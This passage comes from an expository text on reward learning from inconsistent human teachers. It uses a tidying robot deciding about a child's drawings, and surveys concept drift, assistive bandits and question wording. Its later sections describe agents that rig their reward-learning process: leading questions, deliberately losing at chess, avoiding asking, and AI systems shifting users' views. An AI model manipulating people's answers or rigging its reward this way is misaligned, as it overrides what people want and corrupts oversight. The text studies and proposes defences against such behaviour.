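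## When the teacher has no settled concept

The parent can learn from an honest report where the drawing is, but not whether it is rubbish. She called the half-finished drawing rubbish on Monday and wanted it kept on Friday, though she could see it perfectly well both times. Experiments show that people often change their verdicts like this, so a learner can't treat the changes as occasional slips.

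### How often people change their verdicts

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether an item belonged to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit, for 540 pairs, and repeated the questions in a second session. The students consistently said that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with each other about items in between, such as bookends, and often contradicted their own earlier answers. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that the students changed 12 per cent of their answers after a month, and that a later replication found 10 per cent. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* puts the figure for borderline items at up to 22 per cent.

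The students' answers had no consequences, but the labels people give to training data do, because a system learns whatever concept the labels express. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) describe how a person's idea of what she is labelling can change as she labels, which they call concept evolution. In a later talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert's second labels matched their first for 81.7 per cent of the pages, so each expert changed about 37 labels.

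Shankar, Zamfirescu-Parreira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw something similar when people graded the output of language models. Nine practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool that generates automatic tests from a user's criteria and keeps those that best match the user's grades. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Even those who graded some outputs before writing criteria refined them as they graded more, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen, so that person could not have written them in advance.

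The study was small and qualitative, and the researchers supplied the task, so participants' views may have been less settled than they would be about their own work. It shows that criteria can drift, but not how often. Similarly, a parent who has only ever thrown away wrappers may not form a view about half-finished drawings until the robot holds one up.

### Settled views that differ between people

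People can also disagree because each has a stable but different concept. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half the participants compared animals and half compared American politicians. Each person answered every question twice in one session and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50 per cent of the time.

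If everyone had the same concept and answered a little randomly, two people would agree with each other as often as one person agrees with herself. The gap between 88 per cent self-agreement and 50 per cent agreement between people is therefore evidence that people have different concepts. Marti and colleagues estimated that their participants had between 5 and 13 distinct concepts of each animal, and between 9 and 19 of each politician. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, gave similar numbers. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, for example, but were divided over whether seals are graceful.

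The 88 per cent is weaker evidence that each person's concept is settled, because the repeated questions came in the same session. People may have remembered their first answers, and they might have answered differently a month later.

Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They typically guessed about two-thirds, even when almost nobody shared their answer. A parent with an unusual idea of rubbish is therefore unlikely to warn the robot that the idea is unusual, and two parents may give the robot conflicting lessons without noticing.

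### Noise, drift and changing criteria

The parent's answers on Monday and Friday might be noisy reports of one fixed view. She might also have changed her mind during the week, or be moving back and forth between two ideas of rubbish. Averaging her answers makes sense only if her view stayed fixed.

Noise can even be useful. A teacher who never made a mistake would show the learner which of two options was better but not by how much. Under the noisy-choice formula, she makes fewer errors as the difference in value grows, so the learner can use her error rate to estimate that difference.

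The same reasoning goes wrong if she has no fixed view. Suppose she calls the drawing rubbish on half of all days, and the robot has already inferred from her other choices that β = 1. The formula then implies that she is indifferent between throwing the drawing away and leaving it, so the robot might as well throw it away. But her view may instead change from day to day. If throwing the drawing away is worth +1 to her on the days when she thinks it rubbish and −10 on the days when she doesn't, the average is −4.5.

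The pattern of changes can help distinguish these cases. If each answer were an independent draw from a fixed view, changes from yes to no would be about as common as changes from no to yes. Amershi reports a statistical test of this symmetry. Someone who changed 37 labels between yes and no, for instance, would need a split at least as uneven as 25 to 12 to pass the usual threshold for significance. The labels of six of the nine experts had changed significantly, so most of the experts had apparently changed their concept over the four weeks and had not just been careless.

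Other evidence fits the view that a person can have a stable concept with an unsteady boundary. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed the 1978 data. He found that people were more likely to say an item belonged to a category the more typical it was, and that the probability rose along the curve expected if they were applying a similarity threshold. A person could use the same standard on both days and still change her answer about bookends, because they lie close to the threshold. But some items departed systematically from the curve. Hampton traced some of these departures to unfamiliarity with the items, and to associations that made an item seem typical without making it a member.

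Verheyen and colleagues tested whether people also change the standard itself. One person may call chess a sport because it is competitive, while another counts only physical effort. Two people who both count effort may still disagree about whether hiking takes enough of it. The researchers asked 60 students about 132 items in six categories, then asked them again about a month later. Three of the categories were ordinary ones, such as Sports, and the other three grouped items by purpose, such as things you rescue from a burning house.

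For each category, a statistical model then sorted each set of answers into one of two groups, according to which items the person favoured. The model allowed people in the same group to differ in how strict they were. A student who became stricter about physical effort would accept fewer sports but stay in the same group, while one who began judging sports by competition instead of effort would change groups.

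Over the month, 73 per cent of the students changed groups in at least one category. But within any single category, 12 to 28 per cent of those who changed an answer also changed groups, so most of the inconsistent students seem to have kept the same criterion. The model may have misplaced some students, although those who changed groups tended to fit one group well in the first session and the other well in the second. Verheyen and colleagues chose categories already known to divide people, and they expect their figures to be too high for categories in general.

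A robot could look for the same pattern by checking whether answers change together. Suppose the parent sometimes uses "rubbish" to mean "broken" and sometimes to mean "no longer used", and that an old birthday card, like the drawing, is intact but unused. Her answers about the card and the drawing would match every day if she switches between the two meanings, but only on half of days if she answers at random about each. Five matching days in a row would therefore favour switching over random answers by 32 to 1.

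In that case she may have two clear concepts and use them for different purposes. Verheyen and colleagues mention that "fish" can have a zoological sense and a seafood sense. If the parent clears away anything unused before guests arrive but only broken things on other days, the robot can mention the guests in its question and get a stable answer.

Treating every inconsistency as noise can also be unfair to the people who answer. In *Revolt*, a study of labelling by large numbers of paid online workers, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out that incomplete instructions lead workers to interpret a concept differently, and that screening out poor workers does not solve this and can reject honest ones.

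### How often an answer has to be right

An unreliable answer can still be worth asking for if it is right often enough. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that the drawing is rubbish and a question costs the parent 0.2. With a perfectly reliable answer, asking was worth 0.7. Now let a be the probability that her answer is right, whether or not the drawing is rubbish. If the robot does what she says, asking is worth

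0.9 × a × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − a) × (−10) − 0.2 = 1.9a − 1.2

The first term covers the case where the drawing is rubbish and she says so. The second covers the case where it is wanted and she wrongly calls it rubbish. When she says to keep it, the robot leaves it and gets 0.

Without an answer, leaving the drawing is the robot's best option, and doing so is also worth 0. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if 1.9a > 1.2, or a > 63 per cent. If questions carried no penalty, the threshold would be 53 per cent.

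The robot can't check her answers against the truth, but it can ask twice on different days. If each answer is independently right with probability a, the two will match with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

In *Nature of Categories*, the highest rate of changed answers for borderline items is 22 per cent. Someone who changes her answers that often gives matching answers 78 per cent of the time. Solving for *a* gives about 87 per cent, which is well above the limit, and asking is worth about 0.46. By this calculation, ordinary inconsistency is no reason to stop asking.

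But the calculation assumes that whenever she gives two different answers, one of them is right. If she makes up a verdict on the spot, there is no earlier fact for it to match. Her answers could still agree with each other 78 per cent of the time, and the robot could still calculate 87 per cent from that, but the figure would not measure her accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether such cases exist. Verheyen and colleagues report that psychologists no longer count these differences as mistakes, because people can apply a vague word in several equally competent ways. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think that even a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. On their view, her answer either matches that boundary or doesn't, but the robot cannot find out which.

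The robot could instead count the teacher's answer as right because she decided on it, just as a person who names a cat cannot get the name wrong. Or it could count her answer as right if she would still give it later.

These standards can lead to opposite actions. Suppose again that she calls the drawing rubbish on half of all days, and that her view on one day doesn't help predict her view on the next. The robot asks, and she says "rubbish". If her decision today counts, throwing the drawing away is worth +1. If her feelings about it on later days count instead, throwing it away is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5. The robot could not learn which standard to use by asking more questions about the drawing. When the robot cannot get an object back, the second standard seems more sensible, because she will have to live with the result on the days when she disagrees with it.

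A third standard is the answer she would give after thinking carefully. This helps if reflection leads her to the same view every time. But someone torn between tidiness and sentiment may think carefully on Monday and again on Friday and reach different conclusions.

### Teachers who are still learning

Sometimes the teacher has definite preferences but hasn't discovered them yet. Chan and colleagues model this as an assistive multi-armed bandit. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown. In their version, each round has three steps.

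1. The human suggests an option, based on the results she has seen so far.
2. The robot carries out that option or a different one.
3. The human experiences the reward. The robot never sees it and has only her suggestions to learn from.

If the teacher already knows what she likes and only sometimes suggests the wrong option, the robot can choose whatever she has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's total expected loss then stays finite however long the game lasts. With two options, of which she suggests the better one 73 per cent of the time, their formula gives a loss equivalent to at most about nine wrong choices.

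A robot that copies a person's most frequent suggestion can fail badly if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she can keep each finished drawing in a drawer, which is always worth 0.5 to her, or pin it to the wall. A drawing on the wall is worth 1 if it stays up, which happens 80 per cent of the time, and 0 if it falls, so the wall is worth 0.8 on average. But if the first drawing she pins up falls, she will rate the wall at 0 and suggest the drawer from then on. The robot will conclude that she prefers the drawer, and she will lose an average of 0.3 per drawing. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen when the person always suggests the option that has done best so far.

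A better robot would sometimes pin up a drawing even when she had asked for it to go in the drawer. It would do this less and less often, but never stop completely, and would otherwise follow her most frequent suggestion. If she most often suggests the option with the best average so far, the average loss per round approaches zero. Chan and colleagues computed good strategies for a robot that has to choose between acting and letting the human act, and found that they had roughly three phases. The robot first tries out options for the human, then watches what the human chooses, and finally acts on what it has concluded. The first phase appeared only when the robot's model allowed for a human who was still learning.

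A person who learns poorly alone can be easier for a robot to help than one who learns well. Consider someone who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure. With two options that succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time, she would on her own use the better one 75 per cent of the time and never improve. But when she suggests options to a robot, each suggestion reveals whether the last result was a success, so the robot can infer every reward. Chan and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1, a robot with this partner can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly.

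All these results assume that each option has a fixed average reward, and that the human learns it by experiencing the outcomes. But living with drawings on the wall could change what a parent likes. The robot also can't experiment freely with things that are hard to restore. It can take a drawing back down, but it should not shred one to help her find out whether she would miss it.

### When a concept breaks down

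A clear concept can also become unsettled when something new turns up. Suppose the parent has always kept her child's drawings. Each was the child's own work, drawn by hand, and the only one of its kind. Then the child starts drawing on a tablet and prints twenty copies of one picture. The copies are the child's work, but none of them is unique. The parent never had to decide which of these properties mattered, so she may have no answer when the robot asks.

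A reward function relies on concepts from one model of the world, and in a new situation those concepts may no longer apply cleanly. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this problem "model splintering". He calls the task of extending the concepts in a way that serves their intended purpose "concept extrapolation".

The floor meaning and the unwanted meaning of "rubbish" also diverged in a new situation, when the robot found the first drawing. But the parent knew at once which one she meant, and the robot only had to find out. With the twenty horses, a learner can still notice that properties that used to go together no longer do, and list the ways of extending the concept. Choosing between them is harder, because the teacher had not settled on any of them beforehand.

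Training classifiers to differ, as Lee and colleagues did, is a tested way to find such alternatives. It has not been tested as a way to choose between them when people have no answer. A cow in a desert is not such a case, because everyone agrees that it is a cow.

Institutions sometimes settle such cases by decision. Verheyen and colleagues recount that the International Astronomical Union adopted new criteria for planets in 2006, and the number of planets fell from nine to eight because Pluto had not cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. A decision can also be limited to one purpose. Marti and colleagues mention that the United States Supreme Court once ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, so botanists could still call it a fruit.

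The purpose of the old concept can help the robot decide how many copies to keep. If the parent kept drawings because her child would miss them, one copy of the horse may be enough. If she kept them as a record of how the child's drawing developed, one copy is also enough, so the robot does not need to know which of these two purposes she had. But if she kept them to give to relatives, the robot should keep all twenty.

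### Acting without a settled answer

The robot still has to decide what to do with the half-finished drawing. It could choose an action that is acceptable under every meaning the parent moves between. It could leave the drawing on the floor, or put it in a box, which might reduce the reward by 0.1 for the trouble. The table compares these options with asking her once and doing what she says, assuming she calls the drawing rubbish on half of all days.

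| Action | If her decision settles the matter | If her later views count |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it on the floor | 0 | 0 |
| Put it in a box | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask once and do what she says | 0.3 | −2.45 |

Holding back gives up a possible gain of 0.3 to avoid a possible loss of 2.45, but it becomes less attractive as things pile up. A drawing that someone has to step around for weeks is a nuisance, and after a year of keeping everything she was unsure about, the family would have a house full of boxes. There may also be no action acceptable under every meaning, for instance if she sometimes considers the boxes themselves clutter.

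Asking the teacher to decide works better if she can consider similar cases together. Kulesza and colleagues developed a labelling tool that lets teachers do this. A person sorting pictures into "cat" and "not cat" does not have to decide immediately whether a lion or a poster of a cat counts. She can put such pictures in named groups and later move a whole group from one category to the other. According to Amershi, people who used the tool revised more labels, labelled more consistently and preferred it to ordinary labelling.

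The box could serve the same purpose. If the robot collects ten half-finished drawings and asks about them all at once, the penalty for asking is only 0.02 per drawing. The parent can also see what the drawings have in common, which may help her form a policy she will stick to. But becoming more consistent would not show that she had discovered what she wanted all along, and the way the robot groups and describes the drawings may influence her decision.

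Waiting is useful if something is likely to change. The child may finish the drawing next week, or go six months without mentioning it, and either would give the parent a better reason for her decision. If she is torn between tidiness and sentiment, and has no new experience to draw on, she will be just as torn later. She can also lose the choice by waiting. If a robot is unsure whether leftovers count as rubbish and waits a week, they will have spoiled and will need to be thrown out.

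The robot could also ask on several days, or ask several members of the family, and combine the answers. Suppose three people say the drawing is rubbish and two want it kept. By majority vote, the robot throws it away. If throwing it away has a reward of 1 for each of the three and −10 for each of the two, the total is 3 × 1 + 2 × (−10) = −17, so a robot that adds up the rewards keeps the drawing. Adding rewards takes account of how much each person cares, but the robot must be able to measure this on a common scale.

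Either rule produces a verdict that didn't exist before the robot applied it, so somebody has to choose the rule and justify the choice. Collecting the verdicts also takes time. At a penalty of 0.2 per question, five answers carry a total penalty of 1.0, which is as much as the family could gain if the drawing turned out to be rubbish.

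## When asking changes what the teacher means

A parent with no settled view of a drawing may form one while answering a question about it, and the question's wording can affect which view she forms. If the robot's reward depends on her answer, the robot has a reason to prefer wordings that lead to higher-reward answers.

### Two questions about the same drawing

The percentages in this example are hypothetical. When the robot holds up a half-finished drawing and asks, "Is this litter?", the parent says yes 90 per cent of the time. When it asks, "Is anyone finished with this drawing?", she says yes 40 per cent of the time. The robot takes either yes as permission to throw the drawing away and earns +1 for each disposal she approves. Over 100 drawings, it earns about 90 by asking about litter and about 40 by asking whether anyone is finished.

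The robot learns no more about the teacher from the litter question than from the other one. Suppose it already knows both percentages, and nothing else about her would help it predict her answer. Both questions then have an expected information gain of zero, however uncertain her answer is, just like the choice between two identical wrappers. A learner that maximised information gain would have no preference between the questions, but one rewarded for approved disposals would always ask about litter.

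If her later views count and she considers the drawing rubbish on half of all days, each disposal is worth −4.5 on average, as before. The average loss per drawing is 4.05 when the robot asks about litter and 1.8 when it asks whether anyone is finished. If the robot tries both questions in training and earns more reward from one, it will come to use that one, even if it intends no harm and does not understand why the wording works.

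### How much wording and asking matter

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested the effect of changing only the question. They taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game on a grid, then showed them pairs of short routes. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to make people add up the points earned along each route. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to make them judge how far each choice fell short of the best one.

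Each group had only nine people, and the effects were small. Only the question about immediate outcomes shifted answers significantly in the intended direction. Even so, the learner more often learned a reward that led to near-optimal behaviour when it assumed the way of judging that matched a reworded question. In a follow-up with random tunnels on the grid, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points, but the only significant shift was towards judging the decisions. Designers may therefore find it hard to predict how a new wording will affect people's answers.

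These participants all knew the scoring rules, so the wording changed how they applied a fixed reward, not the reward itself. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that in many value-laden cases people have no fixed preference to apply, and that the target of alignment is "partially formed by the asking". They examined 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, some raters may have seen a real difference between the requests, and the requests varied while the question about them stayed the same.

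Asking a question can also make people less critical of what follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The half who first answered two clarifying questions accepted 60 per cent of the recommendations unchanged, against 46 per cent for the rest. Some of that increase is reasonable, because the recommendations matched the preferences they had just stated. But they also accepted more of the recommendations that broke one of their requirements (52 per cent against 39), such as a lock with a two-week wait when they needed it within one. They were more likely to accept an error on a topic the assistant had asked about. An assistant scored by acceptance could therefore raise its score by asking questions, even when its recommendations were wrong.

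Assistants can shift opinions without asking anything. In a randomised trial with 2,004 people, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who read an AI-generated summary reported attitudes closer to the summary's position. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people who used an AI for 28 days. The share who preferred an AI to a human for discussing personal matters rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those assigned to have such conversations with it, and fell from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent among those assigned other topics. Neither study tested whether an assistant rewarded for such shifts would learn to cause them.

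### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn a reward function while they are already trying to maximise it. They call the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations a history, h. A learning process, ρ, gives each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions:

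P(R | h, ρ)

If the robot asks about litter and the answer is yes, the resulting reward function gives +1 for throwing the drawing away. If the answer is no, it gives −10.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward it will learn. To state this exactly, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the process assigns to h, weighted by their probabilities. Let ξ be the agent's prior over possible environments and h₀ the history so far. The process is unriggable if, from every h₀, the sum

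Σ P(h | h₀, π, ξ) × e(h)

over all complete histories is the same for every policy π. The robot's process fails this test. Asking about litter gives an average of 0.9 times the "rubbish" reward plus 0.1 times the "wanted" reward, and asking whether anyone is finished gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. There must be a rule, η, that assigns reward functions to each environment μ, such that

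P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum runs over all environments.

In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say.

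| What the parents would say | Learning process |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says either with equal probability, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker" and the father "doctor", for certain | Riggable |

If the parents answer independently, each reward has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't change the average. But in an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the reward depends on whom the child asks. No rule can assign a single reward to that environment, so the process is influenceable.

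Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that if the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average rewards, and hence the same best behaviour. The counterpart's rewards can be strange. In the example of the child with independent parents, it assigns half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward to an environment where the parents disagree. Where both say "banker", it assigns 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. If the mother says "banker", these two environments are equally likely, and their rewards average to the banker reward.

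An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. White's victory is the goal half the time whether or not the agent switches, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent switches and loses on purpose.

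If the learning process is riggable, an agent may choose something worse by every reward function it could learn. Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both rewards. Asking the father is better by both rewards, since an agent that becomes a banker gets 10 instead of 9 by the banker reward, and one that becomes a doctor gets 1 instead of 0 by the doctor reward. But the agent compares the 9 it gets if it asks the mother and becomes a banker with the 1 it gets if it asks the father and becomes a doctor, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this.

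An agent with a riggable learning process may also choose not to ask. In a simulated version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but the learning process gave each reward a probability of one half until the agent asked. The agent therefore avoided both parents and collected the banker's money, for a nominal score of 4.9 and a true score of −0.1.

### Aiming at an answer the robot cannot change

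Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy based on counterfactuals. If we told an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it could write one itself that is easy to maximise. We could instead tell it to maximise the reward that person would have written if we had never switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own note, but it could not learn from that note what the person would have written.

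To apply this to any learning process, designers choose a default policy, π. They then assign to each environment the rewards that the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

For example, the robot's default might be to ask, "Should I keep this or throw it away?" Its goal is then to do what the parent would have said in reply. Suppose she says yes to the litter question 90 per cent of the time, whatever her reply to the default question would have been. Her answer about litter is then no evidence about that reply, so the robot gains nothing by asking about litter.

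The remedy requires a robot that can predict what the parent would have said in a conversation that never took place. Its designers also have to define "asking" and "parent" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A parent who can correct how her robot interprets her answers therefore gives up some of the remedy's protection.

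A default question can measure the teacher's view only if she already has a settled one, and other evidence may then show that the question was a poor one. If she has no settled view, her answer depends on the wording the designers chose. The robot would throw away 90 per cent of the drawings if the default were the litter question and 40 per cent if it were the other one. Both versions are uninfluenceable, because the robot can't change what she would have said, but neither can supply a view that exists independently of the question. If the designers make silence the default, she may never form a view, and the robot has no answer to aim at.

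It can also prevent useful help. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences, not just elicit them. In its simulated shopping task, people who weren't sure which features they wanted in a sweater could ask for examples or an explanation before they answered. Showing the parent a whole box of half-finished drawings would help in the same way. But if the robot's goal is the answer she would have given without seeing the drawings together, it has no reason to show them to her.

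### Neutral questions and separate questioners

A simpler approach is to word the question neutrally. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) describes an interview chatbot instructed to ask open questions and avoid suggesting answers. A robot could likewise ask, "What should I do with this?" This avoids an obvious push towards disposal, though a parent may still think of tidiness first because a tidying robot is asking.

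Offering her a draft to correct may be no more neutral. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,501 people in the UK gave their political opinions and an AI wrote them up. The participants were asked to edit the text until it reflected their view, but they changed it only 23 per cent of the time. Many of the drafts may have been accurate, since the participants had supplied the opinions. A parent who had not formed an opinion would have less to check a draft against.

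The robot could also vary the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a genuine preference should stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Suppose the robot asks the parent both of its questions on different days, and her answers are independent. She says yes to both 36 per cent of the time and no to both 6 per cent of the time, so a single pair of questions would make an unsettled view look settled 42 per cent of the time. If the robot asked three pairs, she would say yes to all six questions only about 5 per cent of the time, but answering six questions about one drawing would bother her more than getting rid of it would help her.

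Discarding inconsistent answers can change the result. In the harm ratings, the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. For 18.6 per cent of requests, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering produces better reward models.

Designers could instead have one program choose the question and another earn the reward for tidying. This works only if the first program's score doesn't favour leading questions. The study by Zheng and colleagues is a reason not to score it by how often people accept the result. Scoring it by how well it predicts the parent's answers would not work either, because it could be right 90 per cent of the time with the litter question and only 60 per cent with the other. Scoring it by information gain would not favour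 the leading question, but here the program would gain nothing by asking at all, even though somebody still has to decide about the drawing.

### Choosing whose view counts

The remaining replies are attempts to remove the incentive by choosing which of the teacher's views to score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a model for comparing them. In this model, a person's reward function depends on her cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change that state. The agent influences her if it changes the probabilities of how her reward function develops over time, compared with doing nothing.

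In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system scores each moment by his view at the time, showing him three in a row totals 100, so it converts him. Planning only one step ahead would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait is rewarded this way, and the litter question would be too if the robot's score depended on the view the parent held after answering.

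The robot could use the view the parent had before it asked. But if she once called all drawings rubbish and later changed her mind, it would keep throwing them away. This standard also leaves some incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues describe a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored by his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and ignore his later misery. The parent may also have had no earlier view about the half-finished drawing.

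Scoring by the view she would have had without the robot allows for natural changes of mind but gives up any improvement the robot could bring about. Scoring by her considered view requires someone to decide which view that is. The poet's ambition might also be his considered view, in which case the assistant would still lead him into a life he hated.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Their own proposal, ParetoUD, permits a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It then selects a permitted policy that can't be replaced by another that scores higher under some of these reward functions and lower under none. Throwing the drawing away is ruled out because it scores −10 under one of the parent's views.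 Putting it in a box is also ruled out, because the trouble lowers the reward by 0.1 under both views. The robot would therefore leave the drawing on the floor. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings doing nothing may be the only policy ParetoUD permits.
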